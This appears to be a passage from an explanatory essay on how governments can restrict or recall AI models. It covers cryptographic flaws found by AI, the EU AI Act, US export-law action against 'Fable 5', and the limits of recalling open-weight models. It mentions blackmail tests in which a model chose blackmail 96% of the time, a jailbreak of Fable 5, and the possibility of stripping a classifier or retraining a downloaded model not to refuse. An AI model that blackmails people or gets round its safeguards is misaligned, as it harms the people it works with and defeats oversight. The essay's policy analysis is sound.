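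### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

In July 2026, Anthropic published two attacks found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and the other targeted a simplified version of AES, a widely used form of encryption. Publishing them carried little risk because, as Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) points out, neither attack affected systems in use.

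While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI later separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This time they told the US government privately, and on 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) publicly urged an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The weaknesses do not affect the approved post-quantum standards.

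In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed the findings, said there was no immediate threat to the public, and declined to publish their methods. They had restricted access to the findings and were strengthening safeguards against the use of their models to develop similar attacks. They also moved up the replacement of their own cryptography, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

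According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the New York Times had reported that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The joint statement neither confirmed the request nor announced a pause, and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compared the NSA's effort to a secret regulatory regime. A company could refuse such a request, but might hesitate to do so after what happened to Fable 5.

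Outsiders cannot check the December findings, but anyone could check the forged web certificate of 2008. The secrecy should still do less harm than it did after the Aurora test. Utility engineers needed technical details to set their relays correctly, but companies can switch to post-quantum cryptography without knowing exactly what is wrong with the old kind. They do need to know which systems to change first, and conflicting warnings make that harder to work out. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of such warnings had rattled markets.

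### Who can order a maker to act

The European Commission has the clearest powers. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, it can request that a maker reduce a model's risks, restrict its sale, or withdraw or recall it. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the rules with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

The European Commission must evaluate a model and find well-supported grounds for concern before it can request measures against a serious risk. A staged demonstration might prompt that evaluation but could not replace it. The Commission also prefers to begin with technical discussions. If a maker offers commitments during a formal dialogue, the Commission can make them binding, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

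The US government acted faster against Fable 5, but used a law meant for a different purpose. The most likely basis, according to Just Security, was a 2018 export law that lets the Commerce Department send a company a private letter saying it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had regularly used such letters to restrict sales of computer chips to China. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export law unprecedented and said it raised legal questions. The Commerce Department's order took effect immediately and in private, whereas NHTSA can order a car recall only after a public process.

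In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws can bring a dangerous test result to officials' attention, but they do not create a general system for approving or recalling models. In Britain, AISI can test a model with the developer's cooperation and publish the results, but it is not a regulator.

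Congress has considered stronger powers. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a September draft that would also require AI companies to take reasonable care and would override state AI laws. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed his own legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and measures to control the pace of development, but he opposed a general pause. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

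### Why nobody can recall a downloaded model

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because the model ran on servers that the company or its cloud partners controlled. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run their copy without the maker's help. A regulator could order the maker to remove the model from its website and ask other sites to do the same, but existing copies would still work.

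A safer version would not solve the problem either. The owner of a recalled Jeep normally wants the repair, but a criminal who uses a model to find software flaws has reason to keep the old version. The repair to Fable 5 would not work here, because it depends on a separate classifier that someone running their own copy could leave out. They could also retrain the model not to refuse requests.

Medtronic's old insulin pumps could not be patched, but patients could at least exchange them. When a dangerous AI model has been downloaded, nobody can remove the hazard for everyone, as with the weakness in GPS. The model's maker may be easy to identify and willing to help, but still have no way to change or recall the copies.

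An authority that withdraws a model running on its maker's servers will mainly inconvenience lawful users if a freely available model has the same skill. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that Anthropic said could reproduce the Fable 5 demonstration, belongs to a Chinese family of models that includes open-weight releases. Restricting an open-weight model is useful only before its release. After that, the remaining option is to repair the software it might attack, as Project Glasswing has done.

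### Compared with the earlier cases

The Jeep hack led to a recall within two days, so it provides a useful comparison.

| Case | Identifiable maker | Harm visible to a layman | Outsiders can repeat it | Fix available | Authority able to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeep, 2015 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Patch | Yes |
| Blackmail tests, 2025 | Yes, several | Yes, but fictional | Yes | More training | No clear power |
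| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Yes | No | Only with access | Limited release; patches for other software | No clear power |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Yes | No | Partly | Classifier | Yes, through export law |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | Yes | Partly | Only with access | Safeguards; stronger networks | Yes, in the EU |
| Cryptography, December 2026 | None for the flaw | No | No | Post-quantum cryptography | Not for the whole internet |

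In the earlier cases, quick action rarely followed unless a demonstration named a maker. Naming the maker matters less with AI models, because the maker often cannot fix what the model puts at risk. Mozilla had to patch Firefox, and thousands of organisations will have to replace their cryptography.

Visible harm also seems to have mattered little. The blackmail story is easy to understand, but no government order followed it. The US government did restrict Fable 5, over a demonstration that consisted mainly of finding bugs.

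The biggest difference is who can repeat the result. Anyone could buy a Jeep, but AISI needed a pre-release model with its safeguards turned off, which only OpenAI could supply. Anthropic designed the blackmail tests itself, and both companies found the cryptographic weaknesses in their own research. Even Amazon, whose researchers found the Fable 5 jailbreak, was one of Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing.

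Cooperating with a model's maker spares testers the lawsuits that earlier demonstrators faced and gives them much better access, but it also lets the maker decide which hazards become public and when. The maker does not always have a reason to hide a frightening result, because it can make the product look powerful. Open-weight models are an exception to the maker's control because anyone can test them without permission, but they are also the hardest to fix.

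### How much should a controlled test justify?

Supporters of early action argue that a test can reveal a danger before anyone gets hurt. In June, Amodei compared advanced AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, and argued for compulsory technical testing, as the FAA requires for aeroplanes. Project Glasswing supports this view, since developers repaired real flaws without waiting for criminals to exploit them. NHTSA took a similar view in its draft guidance after the Jeep hack.

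The opposing argument is that an artificial test may prove too little to justify an order. Anthropic warned that recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases if that standard were applied across the industry. It still wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe models, but through an open legal process based on technical evidence. Supporting regulation in general is compatible with opposing a particular order, though a company invites suspicion when the order is against its own product.

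The argument against artificial tests is much stronger for behaviour than for capability. Breaking into a hardened network shows that a model has the necessary skill, even if real defenders might stop it. But when a model chooses blackmail in a story with few other options, this shows only that it can make that choice under those conditions, so the 96% rate is not an estimate of how often it would blackmail a real employer.

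Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a common standard for judging jailbreaks. It would consider how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could use it and how easily others could find it. The last two criteria resemble factors in NHTSA's draft guidance. The comparison with existing tools is a sensible addition, since it would have exposed the main weakness in the case against Fable 5. But the companies are helping to write the standard for their own products, so a regulator should check their scores.

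An authority also has options short of a recall, such as demanding a maker's own test results, as NHTSA did after the Jeep hack. Demanding test results for an AI model would take nothing away from users and would require much less proof than withdrawing it. The blackmail tests would have justified asking every maker for its own results, but not withdrawing the models.
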